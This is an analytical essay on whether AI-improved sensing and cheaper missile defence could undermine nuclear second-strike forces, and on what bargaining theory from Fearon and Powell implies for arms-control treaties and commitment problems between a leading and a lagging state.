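# Arms control when AI may threaten nuclear retaliatory forces: treaties, credible commitments and hidden capabilities

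## Nuclear retaliation and how AI could weaken it

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat is credible only if some of those weapons would survive the attack. An opponent that knew it could destroy the whole arsenal in one attack would have a reason to strike first. But even a few surviving warheads could destroy cities, which would make a first strike ruinous for the attacker. The weapons a state expects to be able to fire after an attack are its retaliatory force, or second-strike force. When two opponents both have such a force, strategists speak of mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

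The size of a nuclear arsenal matters less for deterrence than how much of it would survive an attack. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) put Russia's stockpile at about 4,400 warheads in March 2026, but an attacker who could find and destroy all of them at once would not have to fear nuclear retaliation.

Deterrence also limits what strong states can demand of weaker ones. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, explained this in an interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. The outcome of a dispute between nuclear-armed states depends less on economic or military strength than on resolve, meaning how much loss or risk each side will accept to get its way. The US economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has limited leverage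 over Moscow on matters such as territory or the survival of the regime, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war. If AI took that option away, the state with the better AI could coerce its rival without firing a weapon.

A treaty might prevent that outcome by limiting the weapons and sensors involved, but there is currently little to build on. New START, the treaty that capped US and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026. In September, Kimball (2026) wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the Trump administration had since failed to engage constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons. What each side would concede for a new treaty depends on how much AI can threaten a retaliatory force, and on how much each side believes it can.

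### How nuclear forces survive an attack

Many land-based intercontinental missiles stand in silos, underground tubes of concrete and steel. Silos are hard to hide. Non-governmental researchers found China's new silo fields in commercial satellite images. A silo's main protection is hardening. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* describes US silos as highly survivable against anything short of multiple strikes with high-yield warheads. Hardening gives less protection against very accurate missiles. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, modelled a US strike on China's silos. It found that China should expect no silo-based missiles to survive today, and no more than two or three to survive in 2035 even if it kept its new silos fully loaded.

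A state can compensate for vulnerable nuclear forces by adopting launch on warning, in which leaders order retaliation after infrared satellites and radars detect an attack but before the warheads land. A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, so leaders would have to decide within minutes, using sensor data that may be wrong. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early warning system falsely reported an American attack. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear systems, cites this episode among the dangers.

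Mobile launchers rely on concealment instead. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which can hide under netting, under bridges and in tunnels, and move in short bursts at night or under cloud. An attacker would have to find all of them deep inside the opponent's territory, within minutes or hours. In peacetime, however, most of these trucks sit in garrisons at fixed locations, and they hide only after an alert sends them out.

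Ballistic missile submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks almost all radar, so searchers rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided underwater. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) describes how the three largest nuclear powers keep their submarines hard to find and attack. American submarines patrol alone across tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, too large an area for an opponent to search effectively. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect and have to pass the coasts of US allies to reach open water, so they stay mostly in protected seas near home, known as bastions, where mines, aircraft and attack submarines threaten anyone hunting them. Only part of a fleet is at sea at any time. China, for example, keeps one of its six missile submarines on patrol, according to CSIS.

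Bombers complete the set. They sit at known airfields, and their survival depends on taking off in time.

### What a disarming attack would have to do

A counterforce strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss, 2019), a paper from a US weapons laboratory, explains why no country has tried one against another's operational arsenal. The attacker would have to be certain of destroying or disabling every weapon, since a single working warhead could do unacceptable damage in return. Missile defence relaxes this requirement somewhat, because interceptors could shoot down warheads that the strike missed.

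Strategists disagree about whether an imperfect strike would bring any benefit. As Winter-Levy describes the debate, most academics think the United States would gain nothing by destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons, because the remaining tenth would still devastate it. US policy has long followed the damage-limitation view, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that holds this view needs much less from AI before it sees an opportunity to strike.

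The most direct use of AI would be in the search itself. The United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can digest, and software trained on pictures of known mobile launchers could work through them. Even an approximate location would help, because an attacker can bombard the whole area where a launcher may be and would need fewer warheads for a smaller area. At sea, AI could combine faint evidence of submarines from sonar, magnetic sensors that register a steel hull, satellite radar that picks up surface wakes, and underwater drones. Much of this would use data that states already collect, and an opponent might not notice the improvement.

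Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that the obstacles to a disarming strike have been cost rather than physics. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend more than the attacker. If AI took over most of the design, integration and production work, the interceptor might cost $100,000, while a rival without such AI would still pay $1 million per missile. The same savings would apply to satellites. In an earlier, longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, at a cost within the normal range of a superpower's defence budget.

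Pimpale's figures support a smaller fall in cost than the argument needs. At the launch companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and sales and administration another 21 or 22 per cent. Removing both would make the product two to three times cheaper. Pimpale forecasts a tenfold reduction, so the rest would have to come from production and purchased parts. There is some room for this, since a star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost a few thousand. But even a tenfold fall would only bring a $10 million interceptor level with a $1 million missile, and the reversal in Pimpale's example requires a hundredfold fall.

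AI could also help an attacker against warning and command systems. Hacking might delay a response or make leaders doubt what their sensors report, and a delay of minutes could matter. Pimpale notes that a submarine close to shore could fire missiles on a flattened path that cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, while leaders would need fifteen or more to assess an attack and order a reply. But states have prepared to retaliate even if they lose their leaders. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may instruct the commander to retaliate, and the Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation if it determined that the national leadership was gone. An attacker also could not rehearse against the real networks, because the target might take an intrusion for the start of the strike.

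### An example with 100 launchers

Simple arithmetic shows how steeply the attacker's prospects depend on these abilities. Call the state whose sensors and defences may be improving faster the leading state, and the state whose retaliatory force is at risk the lagging state. Suppose that the lagging state has 100 hidden launchers with one warhead each. The leading state destroys each launcher with probability *d* and intercepts each surviving missile with probability *m*. Any given warhead then gets through with probability (1 − *d*)(1 − *m*), and the chance that none of the 100 arrives is

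[1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *m*)]^100.

With *d* = 0.90 and *m* = 0.80, each warhead has a 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 chance of arriving. On average, two of the 100 warheads arrive, and the chance that none do is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of intercepting each survivor | Warheads arriving on average | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 2 | 13% |
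| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% |

An attacker that can destroy nine launchers in ten and has a fairly good defence still has an 87 per cent chance of taking at least one nuclear hit. Seemingly modest improvements reduce that chance to 5 per cent in the last row. They also make building more launchers less effective for the lagging state. Another 100 launchers would cut the attacker's chance of escaping unharmed from 13 per cent to under 2 per cent in the first row, but only from 95 to 90 per cent in the last.

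The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but real failures tend to be correlated. A decoy that fools the recognition software in one forest will probably fool it in the next, and a wrong estimate of how a submarine sounds impairs the search for every boat of that class. Suppose instead that the search works everywhere with probability 0.90 and otherwise fails everywhere, while interception stays as in the first row. On average, two missiles still arrive. The chance that none arrives rises to 90 per cent, but in the other 10 per cent of cases all 100 missiles are launched and about twenty get through, which would be practically impossible if failures were independent.

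The attacker also would not know the probabilities, because nobody can test a strike on every launcher at once. A leader who thought the first and last rows equally likely to be true would put the chance of escaping retaliation at about 54 per cent.

### Evidence on finding submarines and launchers

The most thorough recent assessment of submarine detection is Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (*International Security*, 2026), which examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. The only combination that improved detection was AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, and the improvement was gradual. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

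Work on that combination is moving quickly. In *From Signals to Evidence*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) connected a language model to an array of underwater microphones. An encoder first extracts physical clues from the sound, such as its direction and the steady tones of machinery. The model then compares the hypotheses that a target is present and that there is only noise, and writes a report with a confidence score for each item. The system detected targets reliably against simulated noise and mixed ocean backgrounds. However, its training data came from a physics simulator, and an opponent's newest submarine may not sound like the simulated ones. Peck (2026), in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*, reported that the US Navy tried out AI-powered sonar on submarines at the multinational RIMPAC exercise this summer. Britain is putting £90 million into autonomous systems, sensors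 and AI to track Russian submarines, according to Schuler (2026), in *UK Launches 'Atlantic Net' to Track Russian Submarines and Protect Undersea Cables*.

For *Revealing Imaging Characteristics of Thermal Wakes from Underwater Vehicles Without Cooling-Water Discharge*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 161,485 infrared images over three years, mostly at Tianjin Port, of the faint warm traces that small underwater drones leave on the sea surface. In 93 per cent of cases the signal was weaker than the background. Individual swirls in a wake looked statistically the same as swirls made by wind, and standard detectors failed. One wake swirl correlated more closely with a wind-made swirl (0.67) than with its neighbour in the wake (0.42). The wake as a whole did differ, because it follows the vehicle's path, and the team thinks software built to recognise whole tracks could work. Pimpale's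 scheme involves satellite radar and full-size submarines, so the experiment bears on it only by analogy. Still, it suggests that more images alone will not make detection reliable, because the sea produces shapes that resemble wakes.

Other physical limits also make submarines hard to track. Underwater drones would have to follow a submarine after a satellite had glimpsed it, but basic physics restricts their range, speed and communication, according to Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution, quoted in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026). *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming water is shortening sonar's range in most of the areas it studied. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) concluded in September that the seas remain, for now, far from transparent.

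According to a dissenting article from City St George's, a London university, networked sensors and drones will make even the quietest submarine easier to find. Asia Times reports Chinese claims that an AI-based system could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. The same report cites Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, who caution that such a system would need many layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on how the targets sound. Sceptics of these detection claims have the stronger case at present, at least for American submarines in the open ocean.

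Mobile launchers are more exposed. Radar satellites can observe them at night and through cloud, but the images are noisy and distorted, and *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) notes that only experienced observers can tell similar vehicles apart. AI is getting better at this. In *SAR-RAG* (2026), a model identified vehicles in new images more accurately when it first looked up past images of known vehicles. Recognising a vehicle in an image is still easier than finding it. The standard MSTAR collection places each vehicle in the centre of the picture, whereas an attacker would have to search a province for a truck hidden under a net. Li Bin, in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, judged that fairly simple countermeasures might defeat persistent tracking by space radar, but also thought that China could not count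 on its launchers surviving a large US attack.

Two wars give some idea of how much success against missile launchers can vary. Loss recounts that in 1991 coalition aircraft flew roughly 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, but the official survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any. In 2025 Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 Iranian launchers, about a third of the force. It had spent years on intelligence work and had smuggled drones into Iran. That is still far below the 90 per cent in the weakest row of the table, and those launchers carried conventional missiles, which Iran kept firing during the campaign.

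China's position is worse than these cases suggest, because its force is smaller and its submarines are noisy. CSIS calculated that a US strike in the 2030s could reduce even an enlarged Chinese mobile force on high alert to at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads. The United States now has 44 interceptors, each with a success rate of about 55 per cent by Pimpale's figures. If it fired all of them at 30 warheads without decoys, about ten warheads would get through. CSIS still regards such a strike as a dangerous gamble, partly because it would use up too many of the warheads the United States needs to deter Russia.

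### Whether AI could end deterrence

Pimpale thinks that a sufficient AI lead could make a disarming strike possible in two to five years. The easiest version is a surprise attack in peacetime, when most of the target's weapons are in known locations and only a handful of submarines are at sea. The lagging state could build decoys, tunnels and more missiles, but the leading state would counter each measure faster than the lagging state could devise the next. Greater accuracy would also permit smaller warheads, which might cut civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to consider an attack.

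The slow pace of military construction gives this argument some force. Construction of the first American Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that such timescales may make it impossible to stay ahead if AI appreciably speeds up science. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) give an illustration. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, then by 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the earlier pace. They say that nobody can yet project AI's effect on science with any confidence.

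Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI would end deterrence. An attacker would need to be nearly certain of success against every type of weapon at once, while the lagging state only has to spoil that certainty, often by cheap means such as netting over roads, decoys or faster trucks. Better underwater sensors may even favour the side that is hiding because, as Stefanick points out, they are easier to install and maintain in home waters than off a distant coast. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for twenty years and beyond. Leaders might also be unwilling to order a strike. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s, and a president might well distrust software that claimed to have found every Chinese weapon. The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* grants more to the technology but reaches a similar position.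 It accepts that a large lead could make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk.

Both camps accept that whether AI could weaken nuclear retaliation depends on how fast the leading state progresses compared with how fast the lagging state adapts. Winter-Levy and Lalwani allow that very fast AI progress could make a retaliatory force temporarily vulnerable. They disagree with Pimpale mostly about whether countermeasures need advanced technology, and the record so far suggests that many do not.

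The software part of Pimpale's scenario is arriving years earlier than the scenario assumes. It is set between 2032 and 2038, and assumes that AI systems in 2026 can do one-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability and will reach multi-day tasks in the early 2030s. As of December 2026, the strongest systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Kimball quotes a July warning from leading technologists that they could be close to automating AI research.

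The hardware has not sped up to match. Boeing's large underwater drone, the Orca, is around five years late, and another American design, the Manta Ray, should become operational in about a decade, according to O'Connor. The first satellite of the planned US radar constellation is due in 2028. Pimpale's two to five years also start when a country has a sufficient lead over its rival, not when AI reaches a given level. The essay puts the American lead over China at about seven months. A rival seven months behind would have similar tools long before the satellites and interceptors were in place, unless AI that speeds up its own development widened the gap, as Pimpale expects. A disarming capability therefore looks unlikely before the early 2030s, but it is no longer safe to assume that the danger will begin only in the mid-2030s.

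### Belief in the threat

States may react well before that. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a computer program, VRYAN, to assess the risk of an American first strike. *Out of the Loop Again* links it to the scare of 1983, when Soviet forces raised their readiness in response to Able Archer, a NATO exercise that was not preparation for an attack. A more recent case is Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile, the Burevestnik, which *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) interprets partly as a hedge against future missile defences, although experts see no imminent collapse in Russia's ability to retaliate.

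Pimpale and the sceptics largely agree that such fears would lead states to build more warheads and rely more on launch on warning. Winter-Levy adds that states might give launch authority to lower-ranking officers, which would preserve the ability to retaliate if the leadership is lost but make an accident more likely. Pimpale expects some states to target their rivals' AI and semiconductor industries. Pruet and colleagues observe that a state is less likely to attack if it believes it has time to respond, while fear of an opponent's imminent advantage makes preventive war attractive, meaning the state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. The lagging state cannot easily tell whether its opponent has reached the first row of the table or the last, and it may act on the more alarming guess even when that guess is wrong.

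## Why a settlement better than war exists

War kills people and destroys property, and both governments know this before it starts. Whatever terms end the war, they could have agreed to the same terms beforehand and kept what the fighting destroyed. Fear of an opponent's weapons is therefore not enough to explain why two states would fight. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that an explanation also has to show what stopped them from reaching such an agreement. We can ask the same about a treaty that would protect nuclear deterrence, because it is one of the settlements both sides might prefer to war.

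War is puzzling even when one side expects to profit from it. A state that could seize $10 billion worth of oilfields in a war costing it $2 billion would do better to receive $9 billion worth without a war. Showing that a war's expected benefits exceed its costs therefore doesn't fully explain why states fight. Fearon makes a similar objection to the view that wars happen because no world government exists to prevent them. Without one, states are free to fight, but fighting is still an expensive way to settle a dispute.

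### The bargaining range

Suppose a leading and a lagging state dispute a territory. Let *x* be the leading state's share, between 0 and 1, so the lagging state gets 1 − *x*. If they fight, the leading state wins the whole territory with probability *p* and otherwise gets none of it. The war costs the leading state *c*₁ and the lagging state *c*₂. Both costs are measured as fractions of the territory's value, so a cost of 0.4 is as bad as losing 40 per cent of the territory. The same war therefore has higher costs in the model when the territory is worth less.

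On average, the leading state gets *p* − *c*₁ from a war. This is its reservation value, the least it will accept before it prefers to fight. The lagging state's reservation value is 1 − *p* − *c*₂, so it prefers a settlement whenever 1 − *x* is larger than that, which means whenever *x* is smaller than *p* + *c*₂. Both states prefer a settlement to war if

*p* − *c*₁ < *x* < *p* + *c*₂.

These settlements form the bargaining range. Its width is *c*₁ + *c*₂, so it exists whenever war costs something. Fearon illustrates this with two people who can either agree on how to split $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each, so both do better with any split that gives each between $31 and $69.

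The result depends on a few premises besides the cost of war. The stakes must be divisible. Neither state may enjoy gambling, so each must like a certain half at least as much as a coin toss for everything. Fearon thinks few leaders have preferred the gamble, with Hitler as a possible exception. Each state must also act as a single decision-maker. Fearon is less confident about this premise, because leaders may collect the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear its costs. Such a leader faces a lower cost of war than the country does, which narrows the range of settlements better than war.

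The bargaining range does not require shared goals. In Fearon's model, every gain for one side is a loss for the other, and they agree only in wanting to avoid the damage and expense of fighting. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, objects that Americans wrongly assume their opponents share their goals. This objection is stronger when an opponent cares so much about the stakes that the damage and expense of war seem minor by comparison, because the range is then small and easy to miss.

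### What better counterforce would change

Suppose the leading state's chance of winning, *p*, is 0.5 and war costs each state 0.4. The bargaining range runs from 0.1 to 0.9, with an even split in the middle. Now suppose AI helps the leading state find and destroy most of the lagging state's launchers. The leading state's chance of winning rises to 0.8 and its cost falls to 0.1, while the lagging state's cost stays at 0.4. The range now runs from 0.7 to 1.2, capped at 1 because the leading state cannot get more than the whole territory.

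An even split no longer keeps the peace, because it gives the leading state 0.5 when a war would give it 0.7 on average. But both states still prefer some settlements to war. If the leading state takes 0.8, it gets 0.1 more than it would expect from fighting. The lagging state keeps 0.2, while its expected payoff from war is −0.2, worse than surrendering the whole territory.

In this model, a lagging state that loses its secure retaliatory force faces worse terms, and war follows only if something prevents the two states from agreeing on them. The leading state can thus coerce the other without firing a weapon, as Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe. The same shift in terms would make a treaty hard to negotiate. A ban on the new counterforce weapons would keep the range at 0.1 to 0.9, as the lagging state wants, but the leading state would be giving up a stronger bargaining position and could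 ask for something in return.

### When both sides can retaliate

A cost of 0.4 is far too low for a nuclear war between two states with secure retaliatory forces. Each could lose many times the value of whatever they were disputing. With a cost of 5 each, the formula gives a range from −4.5 to 5.5, which includes every possible division.

| Situation | *p* | *c*₁ | *c*₂ | Leading state's share in a settlement |
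|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate costs of war | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Leading state has effective counterforce | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 to 1 |
| Both retaliatory forces secure | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 to 1 |

In the last row, each state would rather give up everything than fight. Raising *p* to 0.8 would make no difference. The model still implies that peaceful settlements exist, but it no longer helps predict which one the states will reach.

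If both sides can make war unbearable, it is not obvious how either can coerce the other. The political scientist Robert Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, builds on an answer from the strategist Thomas Schelling. A state cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war that would destroy it, but it can credibly take steps, such as starting a limited war, that raise the risk of events getting out of control. Powell measures a state's resolve by the largest risk of a nuclear strike it will accept in order to prevail.

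For example, let prevailing be worth 1, backing down 0 and nuclear war −9. The state will hold on as long as (1 − *r*) − 9*r* is above zero, where *r* is the risk of nuclear war, so it will tolerate a risk of up to 10 per cent. If backing down is worth −1 instead of 0, it will tolerate up to 20 per cent. The state with more to lose by yielding can therefore outlast its opponent, even if the opponent has more weapons.

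A strike that might disarm the opponent would make the balance of forces matter again only if the chance of retaliation became very small. In the earlier example with 100 launchers, the weakest attacker had an 87 per cent chance of taking at least one nuclear hit. If retaliation would cost it 5, its expected cost is 4.35, ignoring the other costs of war. With *p* at 0.8, it would still rather concede everything than fight. If the chance of retaliation falls to 5 per cent, the expected cost is 0.25 and the reservation value is 0.55, so the attacker would reject an even split. But if retaliation would cost 20, an attacker facing that same 5 per cent chance would prefer to concede. The same technical advance could therefore upset a settlement over something vital but not one over a lesser issue.

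*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses a similar relationship as the smallest prize that would make a first strike worthwhile:

*V*\* = [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] / *π*

Here *π* is the probability of disarming the opponent, *D* is the damage if the strike fails, and *I* is a cost the attacker pays either way. If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, raising *π* from 0.13 to 0.95 lowers the prize needed to justify a strike from about 677 to about 6. But the formula sets the value of waiting at roughly zero, so it leaves out anything the target might concede to avoid the attack. By Fearon's reasoning, a profitable strike explains why the leading state would demand more, but not why the two states would fail to agree.

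Evidence from past crises does not settle how much the balance of forces matters between nuclear states. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) examined 52 pairs of opponents in nuclear crises and found that the side with nuclear superiority was more likely to win, even after controlling for conventional strength. *Standoffs*, a book chapter on crisis bargaining, argues instead that nuclear weapons are poor tools of coercion, partly because they are of little use for conquest. Neither work directly measures what AI might change, because nuclear superiority requires much less than being able to disarm an opponent.

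Conventional forces probably matter. Powell (2015) noted in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* that the standard accounts of brinkmanship leave out the military balance largely by assumption. In Powell's revised model, states face a trade-off because using more force also raises nuclear risk. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent if it has a limited conventional option that would succeed without escalating further than the state wants.

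Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models how a conventional war could become nuclear by accident. Evenly matched wars tend to last longer, which leaves more time for something to go wrong. In the model, the chance that a war ends in a nuclear exchange is

*n* / [*n* + *α* / (*p*(1 − *p*))],

where *n* is the rate at which accidents lead to nuclear war and *α* sets how quickly wars end conventionally. With *n* = 0.2 and *α* = 1, the chance is about 5 per cent when the sides are evenly matched, and about 2 per cent when one has a 90 per cent chance of winning. Schram finds that nuclear risk can even increase the conventional forces a defender needs, because the defender must still be willing to fight despite that risk. This would help to explain why both Cold War alliances spent so much on conventional forces although they also had nuclear weapons.

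Fearon's model therefore remains useful for nuclear rivals, although the factors in it play different roles. All-out war would be so destructive that the bargaining range is certain to be wide. The states' resolve and the likely course of a limited war determine where in that range they settle.

### Stakes that cannot be divided

If a better settlement always exists, something must prevent states from reaching or keeping it. Fearon considers three possibilities. The first is private information, where a state knows more about its own strength or resolve than its opponent does and may gain by misleading the opponent. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out, for example, that satellites can show a data centre but not the algorithms running in it. The second is a commitment problem, where both sides prefer a deal to war but at least one would later gain by breaking it. The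 third is that the stakes may be indivisible, so that none of the available outcomes lies within the bargaining range.

If the territory is indivisible, so that one state must get all of it, the argument for a settlement seems to fail. With the original numbers, each state would get 0.1 on average from a war, so whichever state received nothing would prefer to fight.

Fearon doubts that many disputes are like this. States usually disagree about several things at once, so one can concede the territory in exchange for money or concessions on other issues. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Rivals can also take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and avoid fighting over them.

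Such solutions can be politically impossible. A dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War, and no one would have accepted two kings who alternated year by year. Fearon attributes such obstacles mostly to domestic politics and convention. Nationalism, for instance, has made trading land much harder for leaders than it was for eighteenth-century princes.

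Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further and argues that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war. War is in effect a costly lottery for the disputed object, and the states could instead hold a lottery with the same odds and no fighting. If the object is worth 1, the odds are even and war costs each state 0.4, then war is worth 0.1 to each state, while a coin toss is worth 0.5. Even leaders who enjoy gambling would do better with the same odds and no war costs.

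After the draw, however, the loser has nothing and could still get 0.1 on average by fighting, so it has no reason to honour the result. Powell compares this to arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves the parties the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards.

When counterforce is effective, only the leading state has an incentive to break the agreement after losing. A lottery that gave the leading state an 80 per cent chance of winning would be worth 0.8 to it and 0.2 to the lagging state, again better than war for both. The lagging state would accept a loss, because war would be worth −0.2 to it. The leading state would do better to fight, for an expected 0.7, so its promise to accept a loss matters most.

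Powell's logic is convincing, but it does not make a lottery politically acceptable. Other scholars have found that sacred places can seem indivisible to the people who claim them, and that governments can make territory seem indivisible by how they justify their claims to it. A government that has told its public for decades that some territory is beyond compromise could not easily stake it on a coin toss, even if the loser were certain to comply.

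Taiwan is the example that matters most for US–Chinese deterrence. Beijing and Taipei now argue over the island's status, which allows for intermediate arrangements, even though sovereignty looks like something only one government can have. Lin (2022), in *“One China” and the Cross-Taiwan Strait Commitment Problem*, accepts that the dispute began as a contest only one government could win, because after 1949 each claimed to represent the whole of China. Taipei gave up that contest in 1991.

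Lin finds evidence that a compromise over Taiwan exists. In a poll from December 2020, only about 1 per cent of Taiwanese wanted immediate unification, few wanted immediate independence, and most supported some version of the status quo. Beijing wants unification, but Lin says its minimum demand is to keep that possibility open. Relations between Beijing and Taipei improved between 2008 and 2016. Brookings (2026) judged in March that neither Washington nor Beijing is willing to go to war to change the status quo.

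According to Lin, Beijing and Taipei can't reach a lasting settlement because each fears how the other would use a concession. Beijing worries that Taiwan would use greater international recognition to move towards formal independence, while Taipei worries that accepting "one China" would strengthen Beijing's claim and make it easier to force unification later. This supports Powell's view that a dispute over something that seems indivisible can really be a commitment problem.

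The compromise also depends on the threat of force. In a 2019 survey, 62 per cent of respondents would have supported independence if it did not provoke an invasion, and 67 per cent opposed unification even if conditions on the mainland became similar to Taiwan's. If AI changed the expected outcome of a war over the island, it could also change the terms each side would accept, even though the island would be no easier or harder to divide.

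### Why states pay for arms

Arms races pose the same puzzle as war. If two states expect to spend heavily on weapons and end up with an even split, they could agree on that split now and save the money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, or about 2.2 per cent of global output. They find arming even more puzzling than war, because war is rare and nearly every state arms itself.

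Powell observes that a state may prefer war if deterring an opponent indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. In the earlier example, if each state must spend *g* on arms to keep the peace, and a war would end the need for this spending, the range of settlements both prefer to war shrinks to between *p* − *c*₁ + *g* and *p* + *c*₂ − *g*. With *p* at 0.5 and war costs of 0.4 each, the range disappears once *g* reaches 0.4. With effective counterforce, it disappears once *g* reaches 0.25. A deal that removed the need for the arms would restore the full range.

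Some military spending helps keep the peace, though. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) models two equal states that build weapons one unit at a time, where an attacker needs at least a certain ratio of weapons to the defender's to win. They build until neither could win by secretly adding one more unit. If an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, they stop at one unit each. If it needs only 1.5 to one, they stop at three each, and at 1.1 to one they stop at eleven. Technology that favours the attacker therefore makes peace more expensive, and if the build-up would cost too much, the states fight at the start. Detecting a build-up sooner makes peace less expensive, because it limits how much either side can add before the other responds.

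A treaty can save only part of the cost of arming. Fearon (2018) argues in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* that states can limit military competition only as far as a "war constraint" allows. If they disarm too far, attacking becomes more attractive than keeping the agreement. Nuclear rivals must therefore each keep a retaliatory force large enough to survive whatever weapons the other could build before being detected.

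Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse the access needed to verify arms control because inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why arms control is rare, is incomplete in their view because a state can prove that it is complying by giving the other side enough access to its territory. If monitoring exposed every violation at once, neither side would have to trust the other.

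## Why a growing advantage makes promises hard to trust

Detecting a treaty violation helps only if the injured state can still respond to it. A leading state whose advantage keeps growing may eventually be able to break a treaty openly because the lagging state could no longer punish it. A lagging state that expects this has reason to distrust the treaty from the start, and perhaps to attack while the two are still evenly matched. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell showed that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war even when both governments know everything about each other's strength and intentions.

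Most formal models explain war by private information instead, but Powell thinks this explanation fits some wars badly. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and by then the fighters usually had a good idea of what the other side could do. In 1939, Britain moved towards war as it became more certain of Hitler's aims, because it was unwilling to grant what would have satisfied him.

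### When a shift in power causes war

In Powell's model, two states repeatedly divide something valuable, such as the yearly income from a territory. Either can go to war at any time to lock in an expected share of all future income, but war destroys some of that income. Neither can bind itself to a future division.

Suppose the leading state expects to become stronger. To prevent an attack, it must offer the lagging state at least as much as the lagging state could get by fighting now. It can hand over everything in the current period, but its promises about later periods are worth less, because the lagging state knows that the leading state, once stronger, will not accept less than it could then win by force. If even the best believable offer is too small, the lagging state attacks.

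To put this in symbols, let each period's income be worth 1, and let *δ* be the value today of receiving 1 a period from now. All present and future income together is worth *B*. The leading state could secure *M*₁(*t*) by fighting in period *t*, and the lagging state could secure *M*₂(*t*). The most the leading state can credibly offer is 1 + *δ*[*B* − *M*₁(*t*+1)], and war follows if *M*₂(*t*) is larger than that. Since *B* equals 1 + *δB*, the condition rearranges to

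*δM*₁(*t*+1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)].

The left side measures how much the leading state's position will improve by the next period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after each state gets as much as it could by fighting. War becomes unavoidable when the shift in power over one period is larger than what the states would save by keeping the peace.

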